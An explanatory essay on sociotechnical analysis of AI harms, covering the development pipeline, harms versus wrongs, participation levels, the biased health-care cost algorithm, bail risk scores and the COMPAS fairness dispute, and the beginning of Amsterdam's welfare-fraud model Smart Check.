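# Sociotechnical approaches to AI harms: who defines harm, and where in development to intervene

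## The two questions and the stages of building an AI system

A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that make it work and bear its effects. Taking a sociotechnical approach to artificial intelligence (AI) means judging that whole system. The approach developed partly as a criticism of looking for fairness or safety in the software alone. Researchers who use it ask two questions about any AI system that may hurt people: who defined the harm, and where in the system's development did they intervene?

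A pedestrian crossing, for example, consists of lamps, a timer and a button, but also of drivers who stop at red, a law that requires them to, and a highways department that decides how many seconds people get to cross. Suppose the department chose a time that suits a healthy adult. An older person with a stick is then still in the road when the traffic starts, even though every driver has obeyed the law. An electrician who inspects the signal will find no fault, because the problem is the crossing time and whom the department had in mind when it chose it.

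### Where the idea comes from

The term "sociotechnical" is older than modern AI. Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a 2024 brief from the research institute Data & Society, trace it to a group of British sociologists who founded the Tavistock Institute after the Second World War. One of their first clients owned a large coal mine where new machinery had not raised output per worker as expected. The miners had worked in small, stable teams, each with its own tunnel, and were paid by the weight of coal they dug. The new machines needed many men at once, so the teams dissolved and output was counted only as a total. Discontent and slowdowns cancelled out the gains. The researchers concluded that the owner had to treat the machinery and the work groups as a single unit, which they called "socio-technical".

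Sociologists of technology later used the word "sociotechnical" to make the broader claim that social expectations shape what engineers build. The Dutch scholar Wiebe Bijker studied why some early bicycle designs survived and others did not. Gender norms were part of the reason, since some designers wanted to limit the freedom of travel that bicycles gave women. Sociotechnical approaches also have a separate root in system safety engineering, which looks for the causes of accidents in how a whole operation is organised as well as in broken parts.

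In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to machine learning, software that learns patterns from data. Researchers in that field had been writing mathematical definitions of fairness and building models to satisfy them. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of institutions such as employment or criminal justice, and that a tool used within one cannot be fair by itself. They name five "traps", or errors that come from leaving social context out of the model.

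Chen and Metcalf call technical and sociotechnical analysis complementary, since somebody still has to check that the code works and that the system is reliable. They object to limiting responsibility to the software itself.

### The development pipeline

An AI system passes through a series of stages on its way into use, and different people hold the decisions at each one.

The first decision is whether to build a system at all, and for what purpose. A company's management, a public agency or a legislature usually makes it, often before any engineer has joined the project. In 2016, to reduce fraud and waste, US lawmakers required home health aides who work under Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, to use an app that tracks their location and logs their activities. Chen and Metcalf report that the app made care worse, because much of an aide's work does not divide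 into discrete tasks, and that aides felt watched and sometimes criminalised. Better software would have met some of the complaints, but its developers could not have changed the decision to monitor care workers in this way, which Congress had already made.

Someone must then turn the purpose into a quantity a computer can handle, a step data scientists call problem formulation. For example, a hospital may want to find the patients who most need help, but the software has to predict a number, and developers tend to pick one already in the records.

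Data collection comes next. Engineers, or a supplier they pay, decide which records, texts or images to gather, from where and with whose permission. The people whose data is collected seldom have a say, and many never learn that it was collected.

A model also needs labels, which are the answers it should learn to give for particular items. Sometimes the records already contain them, as with a bill or a diagnosis. Otherwise the developer hires annotators, who mark each item (as toxic or not toxic, say) by following instructions the developer wrote. This work can harm the annotators. To build a tool to catch toxic output from its GPT-3 model, OpenAI contracted a firm in Kenya, whose workers had to label material that included sexual abuse, violence and racist hate speech. In Chen and Metcalf's interpretation, the company spared its users this material by exposing poorly paid workers to it.

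At the filtering stage, engineers remove documents they do not want the model to learn from, usually with a word list or a classifier (a smaller model that sorts items into categories). Whoever writes the list or trains the classifier decides what counts as unwanted.

Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, then go through two rounds of training. In pre-training, by far the larger round, a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Image models learn from pictures in a similar way. The developer's research staff decide how big the model will be and how much of each source to train it on. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, for instance through human ratings of its answers or through written rules. The developer's policy staff write the rules, and hired raters apply them. A simpler system, such as a risk score, has only one round of training.

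In the last stage, use, the organisation that runs the system decides who sees the output, which score triggers which action and whether anyone can appeal. It may also add a guardrail, a separate model that checks prompts or answers. Designers can misjudge this stage. Duke University Hospital introduced SepsisWatch, a program to help clinicians spot sepsis, which is often deadly and hard to diagnose. Its designers had thought about the authority of physicians, but nurses and technicians ended up doing most of the work of handling the program and interpreting its output for patients. The program succeeded partly because staff rearranged their routines around it.

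Repair is uncommon once an AI system in use has done damage. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,060 incidents from a public repository by what happened afterwards. They found some form of acknowledgement in 54% of incidents, counting public protest as well as statements from the company responsible. They found a remedy in 15%, and only 6% involved compensation. The repository draws mostly on press reports, so private settlements will be missing. A language model did most of the sorting, and its accuracy on the type of action was 87% when checked against human coders. Errors of that size probably don't explain the whole gap between 54% and 15%.

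### Harms and wrongs

Most writing on AI harm does not define the term, as Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark point out in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (2024). Writers who do define it usually borrow from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom a harm is a setback to an interest, and an interest is anything in which a person has a stake, such as bodily health or a tolerable environment. To find out whether a system harmed someone under this definition, one compares how they are doing with how they would have done without it. The definition is hard to apply in some cases. If one harm prevents a greater one, the person is not worse off on balance, so the comparison shows no harm. People who have learned to expect little may also fail to notice that their interests have suffered.

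A wrong is an injustice that one party does to another, in Feinberg's phrase something "morally indefensible". Harms and wrongs usually occur together, but either can occur alone. Diberardino and colleagues imagine a company whose automated system picks an employee for redundancy, with good justification. The employee is harmed, perhaps seriously, but nobody has wronged them. They also imagine a job seeker who applies to two companies. The first company's hiring algorithm rejects the applicant for belonging to a legally protected group. The applicant, who never much liked that company, gladly accepts an offer from the second. The first company has committed a wrong although the applicant is no worse off. The difference matters in practice because a wrong implies that somebody has a duty to answer for it, and a harm may not.

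Researchers have not fully adopted the distinction. When Xiao and colleagues define harm, they cite Diberardino and colleagues but call the definition normative, a reading that Diberardino and colleagues argued against.

Harm also differs from risk. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) use "harm" for damage that has happened and "risk" for damage that might happen. They argue that most frameworks for assessing AI risk serve the companies that make or adopt the systems and largely overlook the people the systems affect.

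Researchers in this field often discuss two kinds of harm. An allocative harm comes from the unfair distribution of goods or burdens, such as loans, medical care or investigations. A representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group, including by demeaning it or leaving it out. An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that disproportionately returns pictures of Black women does representational harm, even if nobody loses a job because of it.

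Both belong to a longer list. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and sorted the harms they found into five groups. Besides representational and allocative harms, these are:

- quality-of-service harms, where a system works worse for some groups than for others. Speech recognition, in one study they cite, had a word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers;
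- interpersonal harms, where a system damages relations between people or a person's control over their own life, as when a former partner uses a car's app to stalk its driver;
- societal harms, which build up across a whole society, for example through misinformation or the energy that training consumes, and often have no single incident behind them.

The groups overlap, and one system can cause several of these harms at once. The list is based on academic literature, and Shelby and colleagues warn that the literature they searched leans towards a Eurocentric view and is missing work by community advocates. So it was mostly computing researchers who defined the harms on the list.

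### Levels of participation

Affected people are those who bear a system's effects, whether or not they use it. Discussions of how much say they have often begin with Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 described citizen participation as a ladder with eight rungs. On the bottom two, officials only try to educate or "cure" the public, as *The Right to AI* (2025) explains. Arnstein calls the middle rungs, which include informing and consulting people, tokenism. Citizens hold real power only near the top.

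Four levels of participation are enough for most AI projects, and *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022) also uses four. At the lowest level, the developer informs people of decisions it has already made. At the second, it consults them by asking questions it has chosen, in a survey or a short interview, and decides how much weight to give the answers. At the third, people collaborate with the developer by helping to set the agenda and sharing in the work, often without equal authority. At the highest level, affected people make the decisions, which can mean they own the project or can veto it.

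Most projects described as participatory sit low on this scale. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) read 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory AI and interviewed 12 of the authors. In most projects, researchers consulted people about implementation details but made the main design decisions themselves. Many of the researchers had wanted more participation but lacked the time or money, and some used stand-ins for the people concerned, including algorithmic ones. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of 59 studies that used imagined futures to explore technology, similarly found that consultation was the most common level, with 21 studies, followed by collaboration, with 17.

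The stage at which people take part matters too. Annotators help build many models, but they apply categories that someone else defined. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports give people no enforceable influence, and calls for participation in the early stages, when the important judgements are made.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

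In the 2010s many US hospitals and insurers used commercial software to choose patients for "high-risk care management", programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool. It drew on the tool's inputs, its scores and later health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital's system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

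The programme was for people with great need of care, but the tool predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year. Insurance claims record cost precisely, and predicting it was normal in the industry. The Society of Actuaries measured accuracy by cost when it compared ten leading algorithms. However, the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers, such as transport and work, and to distrust and bias in dealings between Black patients and doctors. Because the tool predicted cost, it gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients, even though it did not use race as an input. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8.

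Whether the tool counted as biased depended on the yardstick. The researchers used a test called calibration, which asks whether people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome in every group. For a score R and an outcome Y, a calibrated tool satisfies

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

where E stands for the average. With cost as Y, the tool roughly passed: at the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. With health as Y, it failed. Nothing in the equation tells anyone which Y to use. That depends on what the programme is for, and the manufacturer had in effect answered the question when it chose to predict cost.

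The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data. They used the same method each time, again left out race, and changed only the quantity to predict. The table shows the results for the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
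| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group but made forecasts of spending somewhat worse. The paper's abstract reports a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but that figure comes from a simulation rather than a trained model. In the simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until those at the threshold were equally ill.

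The data also show that human review at a later stage, when the scores were used, corrected very little of what went wrong at the start. Doctors reviewed the scores before patients enrolled, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Random selection within each band of the score would have produced 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Selection by predicted illness within the same bands would have produced 26.9%.

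When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test used stored records, and in 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer were still working towards a version for a future release, so the study measured changes in who would be selected but did not measure effects on health. Later research also focused mostly on fixes. Of the 58 studies in the evidence review *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, 41 dealt only with ways to reduce bias or disparities, and 14 only with the effect of algorithms on disparities.

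The harm was allocative, because places in a scarce programme went to healthier people. Diberardino and colleagues argue that it was also a wrong, even to the White patients who benefited, because an unjust scheme had treated them unjustly too. They concede that those patients would not have felt wronged, and this part of their argument is harder to accept.

Four researchers defined the harm by measuring the tool against illness, whereas the manufacturer had measured it against spending. They intervened at problem formulation, before any training. Their fix was technical and required predicting a different quantity, but no new statistical method. Finding that quantity took knowledge of American medicine, above all that money spent on a patient is a poor measure of how sick the patient is. The fix did not change the unequal spending. The study describes no role for patients in choosing either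 measure, and many of them did not know that such algorithms were in use.

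## Risk scores in American bail hearings and the five abstraction traps

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial, and on what terms. The judge may accept a promise to return, called release on own recognizance, or require cash bail, a sum the defendant must deposit with the court to get out of jail. Less often, the judge orders detention without bail. Many courts help judges decide by giving them a risk score that predicts how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released.

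Selbst and colleagues used these risk scores as the running example for their five abstraction traps. Other researchers have studied what judges do with the scores, and much of that work came after the 2019 paper, so the argument can now be checked against evidence.

One of the most common tools is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid scientists to build it, and dozens of jurisdictions give it to judges (Imai, Shin and colleagues, *Triage Score*, 2026). It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation, which the judge may follow or ignore.

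The designers of the Public Safety Assessment chose to cover harms to the court and the public, namely missed hearings and new arrests. The score does not measure what a defendant loses by waiting for trial in jail, so the local rules or the judge must account for that.

### The framing trap

A developer falls into the framing trap by promising fairness for a whole system after modelling only part of it. Selbst and colleagues describe three ways of drawing the boundary. In the narrowest, the algorithmic frame, the developer takes the data and labels as given and measures how well the model predicts the labels. In the wider data frame, the developer also examines the inputs and outputs, for instance to check whether the training data favour one group. Most research on fair machine learning stops there. The sociotechnical frame also includes the people who act on the model's output.

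In a bail hearing, the tool produces a score, but the court decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. Suppose a developer guarantees that the tool will recommend release for 60% of defendants in each of two groups. If judges reject a quarter of the release recommendations for the second group but follow all the others, the court releases 60% of the first group and 45% of the second. The recommendations still meet the guarantee, but it does not ensure that the court releases defendants from both groups at the same rate.

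Selbst and colleagues' remedy is "heterogeneous engineering", the sociologist John Law's term for designing the human and technical parts together. They ask developers to draw the boundary around at least one technical element and at least one social one, such as judges' habits, the court's incentives or a regulation. They also ask developers to state which parts they included, so that others know what the fairness guarantee covers. Some critics of technical AI safety make a similar claim about safety.

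A randomised trial can include the judge in the system being studied, because it measures the court's decisions directly. Between 2017 and 2019, judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw the PSA in only some cases. A court employee numbered each case as it arrived, and that number determined whether the judge saw the PSA, so the choice was practically random, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the defendant's job and family.

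In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests from this trial. When judges did not see the PSA, their decisions differed from its recommendation in about 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not reduce the judges' errors.

An error here means either requiring cash bail from a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble if released without it, or releasing a defendant without it who then gets into trouble. Researchers can't observe the first kind directly, because a defendant required to post bail was never released without it. But because chance determined whether the judge saw the score, the unknown share of defendants who would have behaved well if released is the same on average in both groups of cases. When the researchers subtract one group's error rate from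 the other's, that unknown share cancels out.

They also compared the PSA's recommendations alone with the judges' decisions. For missed hearings and violent crime, the recommendations produced more errors, mainly by calling for cash bail for defendants who would not have missed a hearing or committed a violent crime without it. A large language model also did worse than the judges.

A risk score also leaves out the effect of the judge's decision. Imai and colleagues point out that it predicts what a defendant will do if the judge does nothing, but a judge also needs to know what bail would change. Bail could prevent one defendant with a high score from offending and make no difference to another with the same score. It may also push some defendants with low scores into crime. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores", which would weigh the likely outcome under each possible decision, but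 they have not built one for any court.

### The portability trap

Programmers value reusable code, and machine learning makes reuse look easy. Predicting who will default on a loan, who will be a bad employee and who will reoffend can all be programmed as the same kind of task, with data as input and a prediction as output. The portability trap is moving a tool from one social setting to another because the tasks look alike, when the tool may be misleading or harmful in the new setting. Selbst and colleagues note that a tool can fail even when moved from one court to another. They also acknowledge that a designer who follows their advice and models one court closely ends up with a tool that fits only that court.

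Selbst and colleagues take their remedy from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French generators and light bulbs that failed after export to West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or how they paid for electricity. Akrich called the expectations about use that are built into a device its "script". Following her, Selbst and colleagues ask developers to write the script down, including the code's intended uses and limits. They also ask developers to assume that an off-the-shelf algorithm will need changes, even if someone has labelled it fair.

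The PSA partly does this, because its scores are the same everywhere but the rules for turning them into recommendations are local. A second randomised trial, in four Utah counties, gives some idea of how much else varies. Judges there made the first bail decision from a paper file, with no hearing and nobody speaking for the defendant. The table compares Imai and colleagues' figures for 9,855 first arrests with those from Wisconsin.

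| | Dane County, Wisconsin | Four Utah counties |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release without cash bail | 64% | 65% |
| Judges released, without seeing the PSA | 74.8% | 18.3% |
| Judges released, after seeing the PSA | 74.4% | 23.6% |

The recommendations were about equally lenient in both places, but a judge who followed all of them would have required cash bail more often than before in Wisconsin and far less often in Utah. Showing judges the PSA made almost no difference to the release rate in Wisconsin. In Utah it raised the rate by about five percentage points, a statistically significant increase. Utah judges still rejected most of the lenient recommendations. They released 28% of the defendants the PSA recommended for release when they saw it, compared with about 20% when they didn't.

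The comparison does not explain why the two places differ, though the local rules, the mix of defendants and the presence of a lawyer could all matter. "Release" refers only to the judge's decision, and some of those defendants stayed in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold. Still, someone who had seen only the Wisconsin results would have expected the PSA to make bail decisions slightly harsher, if it had any effect, but in Utah it made them more lenient.

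### The formalism trap and the COMPAS dispute

Computer scientists who want a fair model need a definition of fairness that a computer can check. The formalism trap is to treat that definition as all that fairness means. Selbst and colleagues list three aspects of fairness that formulas tend to omit. The first is procedure. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be lawful, even though the outcome is the same. The second is context, because only knowledge of a society shows which of the many distinctions people draw are wrongful. The third is that people disagree about what counts as discrimination, and their views and laws change over time.

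Formulas can also conflict with each other, and the best-known example involves COMPAS, a commercial bail tool made by Northpointe. Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the software gives them scores from 1 to 10. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, where courts used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores with what defendants did over the next two years. It counted a new arrest as reoffending and treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of higher risk.

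| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share of reoffenders rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value: share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to get a higher-risk rating. Northpointe rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, using the bottom row to argue that a higher-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. It also objected to ProPublica's cut-off. ProPublica answered that counting only scores of 8 or more made the disparity worse, since Black defendants who did not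 reoffend were then three times as likely as their White counterparts to be flagged.

The exact percentages need some caution because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports an important error in the data files ProPublica built for the two-year follow-up. The main point of the dispute does not depend on those percentages, because it can be derived with algebra.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the four quantities in the table are tied together:

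FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value. The equation follows from counting people. Suppose two groups of 1,000 defendants each have a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40%.

In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people will reoffend. The tool misses 40% of them and flags the other 300. Those 300 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in total, 200 of them wrongly. The other 500 people in the group will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%.

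In the second group, the base rate is 30%. The tool flags 180 of the 300 people who will reoffend and 120 of the 700 who will not, for a total of 300. It therefore wrongly flags about 17% of the people who will not reoffend.

The tool is equally reliable for both groups by Northpointe's standard and misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but it flags people who would not have reoffended more than twice as often in the first group as in the second. If a court required a false positive rate of 17% in both groups and kept the PPV at 60%, the tool would miss 74% of reoffenders in the first group, up from 40%.

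In Broward County, the base rates account for most of the gap ProPublica found. If COMPAS's PPV and FNR had been the same for both races (61% and 37%, its rates for all defendants), the false positive rates would still have been about 42% and 26%.

Chouldechova's result proves that the two definitions of fairness conflict whenever base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. Better programming won't remove the conflict, so unequal false positive rates alone are not evidence of a coding mistake. The choice between the definitions need not be arbitrary, though, because people can give better and worse reasons for each, based on what they think courts are for. Selbst and colleagues suggest that courts might care most about equalising false positives, because those keep people locked up, whereas an employer who wrongly shortlists a candidate loses only the time for an interview. Someone who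 prefers Northpointe's standard can reply that a score should mean the same thing for every defendant, since otherwise a judge would have to read it differently depending on race. Amsterdam faced a similar choice when it tried to build a fair welfare-fraud model.

The equation also takes the base rate as given, and in Broward County that is a rate of arrests. ProPublica quotes Canadian researchers who studied another risk tool and thought bias in the justice system might distort measures of true reoffending. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score can be equally reliable across races at predicting arrests and still overstate how often Black defendants commit crimes. The hospital algorithm had the same weakness, since it passed a fairness test on cost but failed one on illness.

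As a remedy, Selbst and colleagues recommend asking which problems each group sees in a technology, an approach they take from Bijker and the sociologist Trevor Pinch. They warn against "rhetorical closure", in which a system's builders declare the problem solved because the system satisfies their formula. For bail scores, they suggest models that people can interpret and a formal way for defence lawyers to contest a score before the judge. They also want designers to work with advocacy organisations or with defendants themselves, who usually have little say in the design. ProPublica and Northpointe argued over which error rate mattered without consulting defendants in their analyses.

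### The ripple effect trap

A new tool can change the behaviour and the values of the people who were there before it, and a designer who overlooks this falls into the ripple effect trap. Selbst and colleagues describe several ways it can happen in a court:

- Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because they dislike a private company's influence on their work.
- A group that already has power may use the tool to strengthen its position. The same software can serve a campaign to empty jails and, after an election, one to fill them.
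- A goal the tool measures may push out goals it does not. In sentencing, preventing further crime by locking people up is only one of at least seven accepted purposes of punishment.

People may also learn to game the tool. Selbst and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, whose questionnaire asked how many of the defendant's friends had been arrested, a question that invites a dishonest answer. This example may be weaker than it looks, because Northpointe's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that the great majority of the 137 questionnaire items do not feed into the risk prediction, so lying on many of them would not change it.

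The effect on judges is better documented. In June 2011 a Kentucky law, HB 463, made the state's pretrial risk assessment a required part of bail decisions. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only a little, and the change wore off as judges went back to their old habits. Before the law, rural defendants were about eight percentage points more likely than urban and suburban ones to wait for trial in jail. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) recounts that rural judges responded more strongly to the law, and that the gap closed and then reversed.

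The same article describes a similar decline in Virginia, where judges changed their sentencing when they first received a risk tool but later relied on it less. They also continued to weigh factors other than the risk of reoffending, such as the defendant's age.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) separated the effect of recommendations in Kentucky from that of the risk predictions they usually accompany. Judges there already saw risk predictions before June 2011, when the law added a recommendation not to require money bail, but only for defendants with low or moderate scores. Albright compared the change in bail decisions for these defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. Albright also compared defendants just above and just below the cut-off.

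Decisions without money bail rose by about 50%, or 10 to 15 percentage points, even though the predictions had not changed and a judge who used the tool purely for information had no reason to act differently. Albright's explanation is that a judge who followed the official recommendation could share the blame with the legislature that issued it if a released defendant committed a violent crime. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) also treats judges' worries about their legitimacy as an influence on how they use scores.

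The legislature in effect intervened at the last stage of the pipeline, use, and did not change the prediction model. The effect on individual decisions was large but uneven, with Black defendants gaining less from the recommendations than White defendants with identical scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) summarizes Albright's earlier study, from 2019, as finding that the scores had little or no effect on decisions about Black defendants in general. The Intercept (2020) reported a 2019 finding that Kentucky judges more often overrode moderate scores to set cash bail for Black defendants. It quoted Stevenson's interpretation that judges read "moderate risk" as low risk when the defendant was White and as a warning when the defendant was Black.

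Albright's 2024 paper attributes most of the gap to geography instead. Judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the lenient recommendations for anyone. If individual judges treated the same score differently by race, a court could respond by reviewing their overrides. But differences between places can produce a statewide racial gap even when each judge treats every defendant alike.

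Selbst and colleagues recommend pilot studies and "what if" exercises to guard against ripple effects before a tool goes into full use, but pilots have limits. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) replaced the real judges in the Dane County data with simulated ones who responded to the score in different ways, to see how the estimated effect of the PSA would change. Its results suggest that a trial partly measures how responsive the participating judges are. Short pilots also call for care because the effects in Kentucky and Virginia faded, so a short pilot there would have measured the effect when judges were most attentive.

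### The solutionism trap

The solutionism trap is the failure to recognise that the best response to a problem sometimes involves no new technology. It arises because developers start with a model. They can widen their view step by step to include judges, police and local politics, but they never ask whether to build the model at all. Selbst and colleagues think the risk is greatest when people are still fighting over what fairness requires, because code fixes one answer in place, and when the setting is too complicated to model well.

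Both apply to bail to some degree. A missed court date, for example, may reflect a person's poverty more than their intentions. The Intercept reported in 2020 that Kentucky's tool rated people without a permanent address as high risk, on the presumption that they would not return to court. A developer could remove the question about address. A county could also help poorer defendants get to court, which would not require a score.

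To avoid the traps, Selbst and colleagues suggest working through them in reverse order, from solutionism to framing, so that a team first asks whether a tool is appropriate. If the aim is to hold fewer people before trial, they would compare a risk score with other policies, such as a presumption of release for anyone charged with a non-violent crime. The team should go on to the other four traps only if the score still looks like the best option, or if a law requires one, as Pennsylvania's does for sentencing.

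Kentucky has tried something close to that alternative. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. It cut the total hours that arrestees spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests before trial rose by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. Because the programme covered only low-level offences, the study doesn't settle what to do with people facing serious charges. It does show that researchers can test a policy change as rigorously as a risk-scoring tool. The reduction in detention was also large compared with what either PSA trial found for releases, although the measures are not the same.

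### What the traps can and cannot do as an argument

Selbst and colleagues do not treat every simplification as a mistake. They say that including every person and thing connected with a tool would destroy the benefits of abstraction, and their own remedy requires only one social element. A bail score has to leave out nearly everything about a defendant. Its developer can still correctly claim that people with a score of 6 have more new arrests than people with a score of 2, if the data support it. The five traps identify the error of claiming more than one has modelled, for instance that a court using the score will treat defendants fairly.

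It is harder to say when a modeller has included enough. Requiring one social element is too weak, because a model could meet that requirement by including judges, yet leave out the police and treat arrest records as accurate. A better test, which fits most of the paper's examples, would be to include a part of the system if a realistic change in it would change the conclusion. Judges' overrides clearly meet this test. But applying it requires knowing how people behave, which often nobody does until the tool is in use. Before the trials in Wisconsin and Utah, there was no obvious way to predict that judges in one would release three-quarters of defendants and judges in the other fewer than a fifth, or how much a score would change their decisions.

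The ripple effect trap covers both judges who defer to a score and judges who resist it, so either result would seem to confirm it. In Dane County, the release rate barely changed. Selbst and colleagues give good reasons to measure how judges respond, but a court can't use their framework to predict that response.

The traps also forbid little. A developer who has examined all five may go ahead, as long as the documentation states the findings. Selbst and colleagues come closest to a prohibition under solutionism, where they call for "heavy resistance" to new technology if a setting is too complex to model. They do not say who would decide that a setting is too complex, or how. They address their advice to researchers, but a legislature or a court usually decides whether to use a bail score. If a researcher declines to build one, the contract may go to a company with fewer doubts.

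Supporters of risk scores reply, with good reason, that judges without scores are biased too. Selbst and colleagues agree that the unaided judgements of probation officers and judges are "riddled with potential for bias", and they say that designers should compare any tool with the existing human process. But four of their five traps concern errors made in building or introducing a tool, and they give no matching list of the errors a court makes by continuing without one. Someone who used only the traps to decide would probably favour the status quo, even where judges demand cash bail from four defendants in five.

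Albright cites studies from several fields in which algorithms made better decisions than people, but she adds that the choice is rarely between the two, because a human nearly always has the final say. The useful comparison is between judges with a score and judges without one, and so far the results differ by court. In Dane County, the score did not make judges more accurate, and replacing them with it would have led to worse decisions. In Utah, judges released more defendants when they had the score, but release rates alone can't show whether the additional releases were good decisions. Both trials took place under the existing bail system, and neither included a group of defendants whom the court released automatically. They therefore can't show whether automatic release would have worked better than leaving the decision to judges, with or without a score.

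## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare-fraud model

Courts that use COMPAS or the Public Safety Assessment get their scores from outside suppliers, but Amsterdam built its own model, Smart Check, to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city tried from the start to make the model fair. It had reason to be careful because the Dutch national government, using an algorithm to look for childcare-benefit fraud, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

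Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined Smart Check with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and they published their findings in June 2025. The fullest narrative is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a repost of the MIT Technology Review article. Most of the statistics come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists designed the tests and city officials ran them, returning only totals for each group.

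### The aim and the model

Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen welfare applications and send doubtful ones to the investigations department. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes, and payments may arrive late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people", said Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator.

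The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), anyone who receives too much has to pay it back, and the city's aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

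The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, which essentially adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that staff can see what raised or lowered a score. The model had 15 inputs, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. A flag did not lead to automatic rejection. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes a check by one employee, an investigation by a second and a final decision by a third.

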